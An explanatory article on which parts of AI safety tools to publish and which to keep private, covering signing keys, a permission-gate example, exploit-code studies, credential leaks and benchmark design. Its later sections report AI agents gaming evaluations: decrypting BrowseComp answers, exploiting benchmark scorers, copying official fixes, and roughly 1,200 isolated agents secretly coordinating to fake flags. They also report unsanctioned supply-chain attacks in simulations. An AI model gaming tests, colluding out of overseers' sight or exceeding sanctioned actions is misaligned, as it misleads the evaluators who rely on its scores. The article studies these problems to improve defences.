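# Releasing AI safety tools openly: what to publish and what to keep private

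## What AI safety tooling consists of, and what a signing key does

AI safety tooling is the software and trained models that people use to evaluate AI systems, detect harmful content, enforce rules on those systems or verify claims about them. Companies, government institutes and nonprofits publish much of it for anyone to download, but they usually keep some parts private, chiefly test answers and the secret keys and passwords the tools depend on. This practice comes from computer security, as does the principle people cite for it, a nineteenth-century rule about which parts of a cipher an enemy can be allowed to know. The principle applies well to secret keys but poorly to test answers.

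The practical case for publishing safety tools is that developers who build on freely downloadable models often have to add safety mechanisms, such as content filters, while most closed models that companies serve over the internet come with some. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 practitioners, makes this point. It also quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which says security specialists generally agree that open tools help defenders more than adversaries, who in many cases will get the tools anyway. That last point applies to tools but not to somebody else's password.

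### Four kinds of tooling, and what they are made of

Evaluation tooling measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. It includes an evaluation harness, which gives a model its tasks, runs it and records what it does, and a scorer, which checks whether the model solved the task. *Inspect*, for example, is an open-source framework for testing large language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes it with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

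Detection tooling labels content, usually with a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt or an output breaks a policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a safety classifier with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its learned parameters and run it. Enforcement tooling changes what happens to a message, for example by blocking or rewriting it. PAPILLON, which François and colleagues list among the open tools that work with closed models, uses a locally run model to write queries that keep a user's private data from reaching the closed model.

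Verification tooling lets someone check a claim about a system. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a library that signs model files of any format or size and checks the signatures later. They wrote it because the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it, and nothing on a public model hub shows that an uploaded file matches what its makers meant to produce. They propose signing the model during training and checking the signature whenever the model is uploaded, deployed, or used as an input to another model.

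Any of these tools may contain five kinds of material worth distinguishing. Code is the program. Weights are the learned parameters of any model the tool includes. Data includes test items, their answers and sample attacks. Configuration is the settings for a particular installation, such as the score above which a filter blocks a message. Keys and other credentials, such as passwords, tokens and certificates, let their holder create digital signatures or access a system.

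In *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla describes a release that treats code and data differently. Its 0DIN team published a scanner that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, along with 179 community probes (prepared attacks) in 35 families and six more from its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for flaws they find. Only customers of the paid edition get nearly 500 further probes, which cover techniques that are not yet public. Withholding those probes serves both safety and revenue, so outsiders can infer little about the motive from that decision alone.

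Test publishers commonly protect their data in two ways. They can keep a held-out set of unpublished items, which developers cannot train on and models cannot look up. They can also mark published files with a canary string, a unique string that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. Model weights are harder to separate from the data they were trained on. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out that ordinary security engineering keeps a system's design apart from the private data inside it, whereas a model's training data shapes everything it does. They warn that releasing even part of the weights carries a significant risk of exposing that data.

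### Hashes, signatures and shared keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The standard function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a person who downloads a model can check whether it matches the original by computing its hash and comparing it with the published one. However, an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it.

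A digital signature closes that gap by tying the hash to a signing key, a number that only the signer holds. Small numbers can show how RSA, a common signature scheme, works. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3 as her public key. Because she knows the primes, she can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and find her signing key, 7, which she keeps secret. She chooses 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Suppose the hash of her file is 4. She computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then compute 16³ = 4,096, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches.

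The person checking the signature doesn't need the 7. They could work it out in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real keys use primes of around 300 digits, and no publicly known method can factor the product of two primes that large in a practical time on present computers. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.

With a shared secret key, by contrast, a developer and an auditor both hold the same random string. The developer appends the string to a report, hashes the result, and sends the original report with the hash as a tag. Real schemes mix in the key more carefully, but the idea is the same. The auditor repeats the calculation, and if the tags match, she knows the report came from someone who holds the string. But she could also write a different report and compute a valid tag for it, and a third party couldn't tell which of the two had made it. SynthID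 Text, Google DeepMind's watermark for machine-written text, depends on shared keys of this kind.

Anyone can use a public key to check a signature but not to forge one, so a developer can publish it safely. When checking requires a shared secret key, anyone who holds that key can also forge, and each extra copy is another place it could leak from. A developer therefore cannot release a complete detection tool that needs the secret key without also giving its users the means to forge.

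The checker also needs to know whose public key she is using. The usual solution is a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. For example, if a company's release team signs a model file, the company can sign a certificate for the team's key, and a certificate authority can sign one for the company's key. The chain ends with the authority's own key, which is already on the checker's computer. This key is called the trust anchor because the checker accepts it without further proof and all other trust in the chain depends on it. Anyone who can replace it can make any forgery pass. The model-signing library also accepts self-signed certificates, in which only the holder vouches for the key, so the checker has to get the certificate through a route she already trusts.

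When a signing key is stolen, its owner needs to revoke the key or its certificate, which means declaring that it should no longer be trusted. Threshold signing reduces the risk beforehand by requiring a set number of key holders to act together to make a signature. A transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but does not allow secret changes or removals, helps owners notice signatures they never made.

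A valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the model is safe, or that a company's servers run the signed file. Checking what the servers run needs attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running. Attestation typically comes from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator.

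### Kerckhoffs's principle and the kind of secret it assumes

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He applied this to the material part of the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and expressly excluded the key. He reasoned that an army has to give this equipment to many people, any of whom may lose it in battle, so the enemy could obtain it even without a traitor. The modern form of the principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

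Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that the third requirement gets less attention. Under it, the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The second requirement depends heavily on this one. An army can tolerate losing a cipher machine because the remaining secret is small enough for a few people to guard and easy enough to replace after a leak. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but thought it a mistake to count on it through a long campaign.

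None of this means that anyone has to publish. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built design may slow an attacker down, but they think it is a mistake to rely on that secrecy. Kerckhoffs, though, had another reason to favour openness. He wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach in public, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes that give keys away.

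Carlini, Athalye and colleagues brought the principle into machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argue that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small secret if there is an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to every output of a network, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the output he expected from the output he received. A signing key meets both conditions, since its owner can generate another in moments and can publish any number of signatures without revealing it.

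Test answers do poorly on the first condition. If a test leaks, somebody has to write, check and calibrate new questions, and scores on the new test may not be comparable with scores on the old one. Nobody can recall an answer once it has entered a model's training data. Test answers may not meet the second condition either, because running a test requires showing the model the questions.

A classifier's weak spots are inputs that it gets wrong. They are flaws more than secrets, because nobody chose them and the developer does not have a full list. Replacing them means retraining the classifier, which may well produce new ones. Attackers can also find them by querying the classifier. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which an attacker who saw only a model's labels could still recover how its output responds to small changes in the input, which is the information needed to construct an error.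 Withholding the weights may make that search slower or more costly, which can be worthwhile, but Kerckhoffs told armies not to depend on this kind of protection.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge a difference between AI systems and ciphers. Once people know which measure decides something important, they start to game it, and it stops measuring well. Full disclosure can therefore make an AI system or its test less useful for its purpose, and Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this effect in security research. They do not conclude that developers should hide their metrics, because an analyst who cannot see them will only partly understand the system.

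### The parties, and two ways to undermine governance

Several parties have a stake in a release. The user runs the tool or relies on a system the tool guards. An outside attacker wants to get past the tool or forge its marks. The auditor checks the developer's claims for someone else. The developer builds the AI system, and often also writes the tooling and holds the keys.

The fifth is the model under test, which has no counterpart in Kerckhoffs's army. Published code can end up in a model's training data, and a model with web access can fetch the repository during the test. Anthropic, which created the open testing tool Petri, says that if a model is aware of the evaluation, the researcher can no longer see how it behaves in general. Models under test have also acted outside their instructions. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations,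 carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result is a reason to count the model among the possible adversaries when deciding what to publish, although it does not show a model using published test code to cheat.

AI governance, meaning the rules for AI systems and the means of enforcing them, can fail because outsiders evade a filter or forge a signature, or because the developer misreports what it runs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats the corresponding capacities separately. Security protects a system's components from unauthorised access, use or tampering, and verification lets developers or third parties check claims about the system.

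A signing key protects users much better against outsiders than against a dishonest developer. Suppose a company publishes a safety classifier, signs it, and then runs a laxer version on its own servers, or the same version with the blocking threshold set so high that it stops almost nothing. The signatures on the published files are still valid, because the company made them with its own key. To catch this, an auditor needs evidence from the running system, and may need to see settings and test items that the company has good reason to keep from attackers.

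## Sorting the parts of a tool before release

Teams rarely release a safety tool in full. Its repository usually contains code that anyone may read alongside passwords, settings and records that could do harm if misused, so the team has to decide part by part what to publish. It starts by listing every component, including those nobody thinks of as the product, such as build scripts, example configuration files, recorded test runs and comments in the code.

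### Four questions and four outcomes

The team then asks the same questions about each entry on the list:

1. What would an attacker gain from having it?
2. Could its owner replace it once an attacker knew it?
3. Who needs it in order to check a claim?
4. Could the owner undo the release?

How much a release helps an attacker depends on what he could get without it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, points out that publication helps attackers little if they would obtain the knowledge anyway, for example from one another or from someone else's paper, or if they could not understand and apply it. But attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, to improve an attack, so a defensive component is not automatically safe to publish.

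Replacement is a question of time and cost, which are small for a key and large for a set of test answers.

When the team asks who needs a component to check a claim, it has to name both the claim and who would check it. No one needs the signing key to check a claim, because people verify signatures with the public key.

Nobody can recall a public download, but the copies don't always stay harmful. Revoking a leaked password makes it useless to anyone who kept it, while a leaked medical record can still do harm. A developer can end an auditor's supervised visit more easily than it can withdraw a file, so an unsure team has reason to start with supervised access.

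The team has four options for each component. It can publish the component or disclose it to auditors, meaning that named people see it under agreed conditions. Several parties can hold the component jointly, so that none of them can use it without the others, or one owner can hold it alone.

A workable rule is to publish any component that would give an attacker little help. Components that would help an attacker go to auditors if outsiders need them to check a claim. Otherwise the team keeps them private, and shares control with other parties where misuse by a single holder, including the developer, would be hard to repair. Joint control is slow, so it suits components that people rarely use.

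*Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to the software that detects it, describes a release in which the researchers publish the detector and withhold the details of the attacking program. They had already stopped using the operating parameters that appear in the paper. They are also preparing a harmless version of the malware generator, whose code leaves out payload encryption and live control addresses entirely. Disabling these features in the settings would not be enough, because anyone with the source code could easily turn them back on.

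### A permission gate, part by part

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Before each payment, the agent sends a request to a permission gate. The gate's engine compares the request with a file of rules and decides whether to allow it, refuse it, or ask a person. The gate signs the decision, and the payment system pays only if the signature is valid. One rule allows payments of up to 500 euros without a person's approval.

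The company and the gate are invented, but *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real gateway of a similar kind. The gateway's public part checks an agent's permissions, holds risky actions for human review and logs the results. Each company's data models and business rules stay private, behind adapters that connect them to the gateway.

| Component | Attacker's gain | Replacement | Who needs it to check a claim | After release | Outcome |
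|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine code | Can search for bugs and rehearse attacks offline | New version, if users install it | Anyone asking whether the gate applies rules correctly | Copies remain, but fixes reduce their value to attackers | Publish |
| Rule format | Almost nothing | Slow, because every rule file depends on it | Anyone who writes or reads rules | Copies remain and do little harm | Publish |
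| Production rules and thresholds | Can plan payments that stay just under a limit | Quick for a number, slow for a business policy | An auditor asking what the gate really blocks | Copies stay useful until the rules change | Disclose to auditors |
| Test suite: ordinary tests | Little | Easy | Anyone who changes the engine | Copies remain and do little harm | Publish |
| Test suite: unfixed bypasses and held-out cases | Ready-made attacks, or the answers | Slow | An auditor measuring how often the gate fails | Bypasses lose value after a fix, but held-out cases lose their use for good | Disclose to auditors |
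| Public key | Nothing, since it cannot forge | New key pair | Anyone checking a signed decision | Copies remain and do no harm | Publish |
| Signing key | Can forge approvals | Quick, but it casts doubt on earlier signatures | Nobody | Revocation works once checkers hear of it | Hold alone, on the gate's hardware |
| Key that certifies the signing key | Can pass off a false key as the gate's | Slow, because every checker must install a new trust anchor | Nobody | As above, but slower | Hold jointly |
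| Deployment token | Can install an altered gate or altered rules | Minutes | Nobody | Revocation stops further use but does not reverse what the attacker did | Hold alone |
| Logs | Learns suppliers' details and which requests succeed | None | An auditor checking past decisions | Private details stay exposed | Disclose to auditors |

The production rules are the hardest part to sort. An attacker who knows the 500-euro limit can send ten invoices for 499 euros. But an agent can discover a private limit by asking for 600 euros, then 550, and so on, because the gate has to respond. A threshold therefore fails the standard that Carlini and colleagues set for a good secret. The company should write rules that still work when the attacker knows them, for example by also capping the total each supplier can receive in a day. Keeping the numbers private then only delays attackers. Zhu and colleagues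 likewise assume that attackers can see whatever the agent sees, including error messages. Their gateway therefore shows an agent only the tools it may use, and they advise removing revealing details from errors.

An auditor who reads the rules also needs to know that they are in force. The gate can include the hash of its rule file in every decision it signs, and the auditor can hash the file she received and compare the two. If the rule file is short and easy to guess, an outsider who sees the hash could test guesses against it. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and showing the string only to the auditor.

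This doesn't protect her from the company, which could use its signing key to produce a second, cleaner set of decisions for her visit. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases from their design, saying that the protocol cannot guarantee safety against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway.

The company keeps its two secret keys in different places because it uses one far more often than the other. The gate may sign thousands of decisions a day, too many for people to approve individually. The company might use the certifying key only once a year, so threshold signing could require any three of five holders to act together, and some holders could work outside the company. That would stop the company from quietly certifying a new key, but it would not control what the gate signs with its existing key.

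Detailed logs make decisions easier to check but put privacy at risk. With the published engine, the production rules and the original requests, an auditor could run past requests through the gate again and see whether the decisions match. Zhu and colleagues advise against logging full requests and forbid raw credentials in the audit log. Both precautions are sensible, but auditors can't rerun requests from a log that omits them. The company could keep the full requests in a separate encrypted store for auditors, though it would then have to protect that store too.

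A gate that used a safety classifier instead of written rules would be harder to sort, because people disagree about whether publishing a classifier's weights helps defenders more than attackers.

### The case for openness, and secrecy as an extra layer

The company publishes the gate's engine so that more people can look for faults in it, other companies can reuse it, and users can check claims about it for themselves. François and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, and add that developers currently build overlapping safety tools that often do not work together, which raises the time and cost of using any of them. A team that runs its own copy of a tool also decides when to update it, whereas a supplier can change a hosted service without warning.

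Outsiders cannot check some claims about closed systems. One example is a classifier's average precision, a standard measure of how well its scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. A tester needs the score for each item to compute it, but some closed services return no probability scores. The tester can then count mistakes at the supplier's chosen setting but cannot see how the classifier would do at another.

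These are the judgments of practitioners who met to support open AI, and they did not measure how many faults publication uncovers. Published code may also go unread. The benefits of publishing are largest for parts that many people use. Hundreds of companies might run the gate's engine, but no other company has the same suppliers and payment rules, so publishing those rules would attract few useful reviewers and some attackers.

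Secrecy can be a sensible addition to a sound design. It slows attackers down and forces them to make trial requests that may expose them. However, it also keeps out people who would have reported faults, and it lets developers hide weak rules behind a security argument. As a precaution, the team can write down before the release what it will do if each withheld part leaks. If it has no plan for a leak of the production rules, the gate depends too heavily on keeping them secret.

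The case for publishing a defence is strongest when knowing how it works does little to help an attacker. *Whetstones* claims that its own detector meets this condition. It argues that malware could evade the detector only by behaving like harmless software in eight respects at once and over long periods, which would leave the malware little room to attack.

### What happened when people published exploit code

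François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency on the consensus that open tools help defenders more than attackers, but that consensus is also expert opinion. Researchers have measured the effects of a narrower case, publishing exploit code, which is a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw in someone's software. Most of those measurements suggest that publication helps attackers more, at least when no fix exists yet.

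The most detailed study is Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells software for managing software flaws, commissioned it and supplied scans from nearly 500 organisations covering 13 million devices and other assets. The analysts combined these scans with records of attacks from network sensors and other sources. They studied 59,695 flaws added to the main public list between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers used about 20% of the flaws with exploit code and less than 3% of the others.

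Attacks came on average 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the fix than when it appeared afterwards. The analysts tested three explanations:

- *Early code makes organisations repair sooner.* It did not. They took 63 days on average when the code came first and 53 days when the fix came first.
- *Early code only helps defenders notice attacks sooner.* This would require detection signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, to arrive earlier. They arrived later when the code preceded the fix.
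- *Early code lets attackers start sooner.* The analysts could not reject this one.

Among flaws that attackers had used, those with published code attracted almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

The analysts overstate their case when they say they ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. People tend to write exploit code for flaws that are easy to use or that affect popular software, and attackers prefer those flaws too. Public code may also make it easier to write the signatures that sensors use to count attacks, so part of the 15-fold difference could be a difference in detection. Across software makers, the analysts found only a fairly loose relationship between the share of a maker's flaws that had exploit code and the share that attackers used.

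The objection about popular flaws applies less to a comparison over time. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first report in the series, found that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code was released. Better detection signatures could still explain some of that increase.

Recorded dates of first exploitation can be wrong. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined open records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest available date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. They also found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. This kind of error makes publication and attack appear to coincide. It may not affect the results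 from Cyentia's analysts, who relied partly on direct detections from network sensors, but it is a reason not to rely on an exact figure such as 98 days.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is a more recent study of what happens when only defenders receive a powerful tool. In April 2026, under its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. The study compares these firms mainly with Chinese technology firms, which could not obtain the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, without taking longer to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%.

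However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Because disclosures more than doubled, the share of flaws exploited would have fallen by over half even if attackers had carried on as before. The result therefore shows that the extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, but not that attacks became rarer. Mosk also notes that Anthropic chose the firms and that he could not see whether users installed the fixes. The study had no comparison group in which everyone had the model, so it cannot show that restricting the model worked better than publishing it would have.

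Restricting access also led independent researchers, who were excluded, to work elsewhere. Those who had worked only on the favoured firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. The firms found enough flaws themselves to more than offset this drop, but fewer outsiders were looking for them.

None of these studies measured the release of a permission gate or a filter. Their results apply most directly to one row of the table, the test cases that contain working bypasses. A team should fix the bypass first, give users time to install the fix, and then publish the test. Cyentia Institute recommends leaving such a gap between releasing a fix and publishing exploit code. The length of the gap should depend on how quickly users update. Organisations fixed half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux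 and SAP software. The team can publish the test fairly soon if the gate updates itself, but if users download it once and never update it, some copies will still be vulnerable years later.

### Clearing the repository

A repository can contain things that nobody listed when sorting the tool's parts. Zhu and colleagues expected people to extract OpenPort from private systems, and they worried about accidentally releasing credentials, internal host names or traces of a private product. To guard against this, they use a release gate, a single-command script that runs a series of checks before publication.

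The release check first builds the software and runs its unit tests, which check individual functions. A conformance test then acts as an outside client, sending requests to the running gateway and checking the responses. A safety scan searches for environment files (where developers often keep passwords), common patterns of keys and tokens, and markers of private systems. Finally, a boundary-leak scan looks for project-specific words that would reveal the private code or infrastructure the software came from.

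Version 0.1.0 passed all 20 unit tests, which included 80 malformed requests that caused no server errors. The scans found no environment files, common secret patterns or forbidden markers. Zhu and colleagues note that they had tested the limit on the number of agent requests only as a separate piece of code, and had not yet tested whether audit records were complete. The scans can find only the patterns and words that somebody thought to include.

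They describe scanning the public files but do not mention earlier versions. Earlier versions matter because Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, keeps old versions of every file. If a developer commits a password on Monday and deletes it on Tuesday, the current files look clean, but anyone who downloads the full repository can read Monday's version. So the team has to scan every past version on every branch.

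It is often safer to copy the cleaned files into a new repository and keep the old history private. Outsiders then cannot see how the code developed, which reviewers sometimes want to know. A team that wants to share the history can rewrite it to remove the secret, but must do this before publishing, because rewriting does not change copies that other people have already made.

Internal names need a separate search. A host name such as "dc01.corp.local" gives no access by itself, but it shows an intruder what to look for once inside the network. General scanners can't recognize a company's internal names, so the team has to supply a list. It should keep that list out of the public repository, where it would reveal the names. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of prompts into which people had pasted working keys and infrastructure details, uses two levels of access. The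 public text omits the exact names of storage locations, but vetted users get them so they can find and remove those names in the data.

Automatic scanning also misses secrets that do not look like code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. Existing detectors do not cover credentials written in the plain-language instructions or printed by a script into the text the model reads. Safety tools contain a lot of similar text, including prompts and recorded conversations with models, and a person should read it before release.

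When a scan finds a working credential, the owner has to revoke it and issue another. Deleting it is not enough, because somebody may already have copied it. OpenPort's procedure for routine changes is to issue a new key, let both keys work while users switch over, and then revoke the old one. If the old key is already public, the overlap also gives a thief time to use it, so revoking it at once is usually better, even if that causes an interruption.

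The owner need not wait for proof of theft before replacing a credential. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to stored secrets in 2024. Hugging Face advised the affected users to replace their credentials, although the access did not prove that the intruder had taken all of them.

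Many owners do not revoke leaked credentials. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials that had leaked in public code and had worked in 2022. In January 2026, more than 64% of them still worked.

### How often credentials leak

The most thorough survey of leaks at AI companies is the *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz. It covered the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, except for the few with no presence on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It found verified leaks at 65% of the companies it covered.

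Wiz's broad search explains part of that high figure. It covered full version histories, deleted copies of repositories, logs from automated builds, small files that people had shared separately, and the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on the site. A scan limited to companies' current official code would presumably have found fewer leaks. The figure is a percentage of companies, not of repositories, and it isn't specific to safety tools.

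Some of the leaks were serious. At one unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data of many private models.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) looked at applications on sites that host AI models and found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 of them. The most common type was the RSA private key, with 662 cases. Some of these may be signing keys, but the count does not show what each key was for. Hugging Face's built-in secret scanner had missed a substantial number of the tokens.

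GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets across all public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company sells secret detection. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* warns that an earlier count of this kind was not a census. The total depends on what the detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates, and a detected secret may no longer work.

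When Wiz tried to tell the companies what it had found, almost half of its reports reached nobody or got no response. Many companies had no official channel for receiving them. Before publishing a tool, a team should set up an address for security reports and make sure somebody checks it.

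## Publishing evaluation code without giving away the test

Publishing an evaluation carries a different risk from publishing a permission gate. An attacker who reads the gate's rules still has to act on them, but a model that has seen a test's answers can score higher without any attack, and that score misleads everyone who relies on it. Testers therefore have to decide separately whether to publish each part of the test.

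### What each part gives away

Suppose a test requires an AI agent to repair a faulty program. The harness runs the agent, and the task consists of the faulty program and a description of the fault. The answer is a working repair, and the scorer checks the agent's repair.

| Part | What outsiders can do once it is public | How publication can spoil the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Repeat the test under the same conditions | Agents can look for ways out of the test environment |
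| Tasks | Judge whether the test measures what the tester claims, and find ambiguous or impossible tasks | Developers can train on them, and models can recognise them |
| Answers | Find mistakes and recalculate scores | Models can memorise them or look them up |
| Scorer | Find right answers that it rejects and wrong ones that it accepts | Agents can aim for whatever it accepts |

Outsiders can find real errors in a published test. OpenAI's GraphWalks, for example, describes a large network of points and asks a model which of them lie a given number of steps from a starting point. In many problems no points qualified, but OpenAI's suggested scorer gave no marks to a model that correctly returned an empty list. Anthropic noticed this while testing one of its own models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 prints the old and new scoring code side by side. Anthropic also corrected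 24 wrong answers in the shorter problems and reworded an instruction that models had understood in two ways. A competitor could make these repairs because OpenAI had published the answers and the suggested scorer.

Such repairs make scores harder to compare. A result on Anthropic's version of GraphWalks is not strictly comparable with one on the original. Anthropic also changed the AI model in the official grader for WebArena, a test of web browsing, and rewrote the grader's prompt. Readers can allow for these changes only if the developer reports them.

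Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined how easily an agent could cheat on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). They built BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws and write a program that exploits them. The program may use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, and it got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

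Some of the flaws came from where the benchmark's developers had put the scoring checks or the answers. SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, ran its checks in an environment that the agent's submission could alter. It also left answers where the agent could find them, as did other benchmarks. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' version histories. Keeping the code private would not have fixed either problem, because an agent can explore its environment during the test.

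Public code also let outsiders repair the flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues repeatedly attacked and patched four benchmarks with sounder designs, reducing the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of them, BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks after at most three rounds of patching. Because the same tool was used to find the flaws and test the repairs, another attacker might still find something. But these results favour publishing the harness and scorer early, before anyone relies on the scores, while keeping the answers elsewhere.

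### BrowseComp's encrypted answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that test whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Its answers are encrypted, but the key is in the public source code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and decrypted its answers in two runs. Anthropic called these the first documented cases of a model doing this without being told beforehand which test it was taking.

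Both runs began as ordinary searches. In one, the model processed about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and searched in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred from the very specific wording that the question might come from a test. It checked known benchmarks until it reached BrowseComp, found the encryption method and key in the public code, and wrote its own decryption program. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all the answers. In one run it confirmed the answer with a normal web search, and in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

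BrowseComp used XOR encryption, which compares each bit of the text with a bit of the key and writes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The letter P is 01010000 in standard computer code. With the key 00110101 it becomes 01100101, and applying the same key again gives back 01010000, or P. XOR with a short, repeated key is a weak cipher, but the model read the key instead of breaking the cipher. The strongest cipher would have failed in the same way, because anyone who has the key can decrypt the text.

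The makers had a reason to publish the key, since anyone who runs the scorer needs the answers. Encryption of this kind keeps plain answers out of search results and makes developers less likely to train on them by accident. It doesn't stop a reader who wants the answers and can follow the code. Until recently that reader would have been a person, but the model under test can now do it too, so the key has to be somewhere the model cannot reach.

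Anthropic corrected its scores on 6 March 2026. In the multi-agent setup, where one agent delegates searches to others, an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions, presumably including the two decryptions. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran the 11 questions. The model got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent setup, the check flagged three further solutions, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking all 11 multi-agent solutions wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score to 85.94%, so the choice of how to treat flagged answers affected the score more than the net effect of the leaks did.

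The effect on the scores was small partly because most attempts failed. The Decoder reports 16 more tasks in which the model tried the same strategy but was blocked by obstacles such as an unreadable file or a login page. Those obstacles were accidental, and a model with better tools could get past them. Anthropic did not regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. That is a fair judgment of the model's conduct, but a decrypted answer still doesn't measure how well the model finds obscure facts.

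Anthropic takes further precautions with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. It stops the model from searching or opening a list of known sites, has a second model review every transcript for signs that the first found the answers online, and manually checks the flagged transcripts. This takes a lot of work and can still miss cheating: an improved check later found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Blocklists also cover only known copies, and in the BrowseComp case the model succeeded by finding a second copy.

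### The ExploitGym scorer

Some tests have no answer key to steal, so a cheating agent has to deceive the scorer. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used software. In each task, the agent receives a flaw and must turn it into a working attack on a test system. To pass, the agent must submit a flag, a piece of data it should be able to get only by breaking in. An AI judge must also conclude from the record of the run that the agent used the assigned flaw.

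The judge makes a large difference to the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed the judge on only 120 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and passed on 157. In many of the other cases, the agent had found a different flaw that was easier to exploit. To test the judging, two of the researchers labelled 58 recorded runs. One AI judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 58, and another's matched on 56.

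In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found ways to exchange messages. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had a general method for producing correct flags without attacking the test systems.

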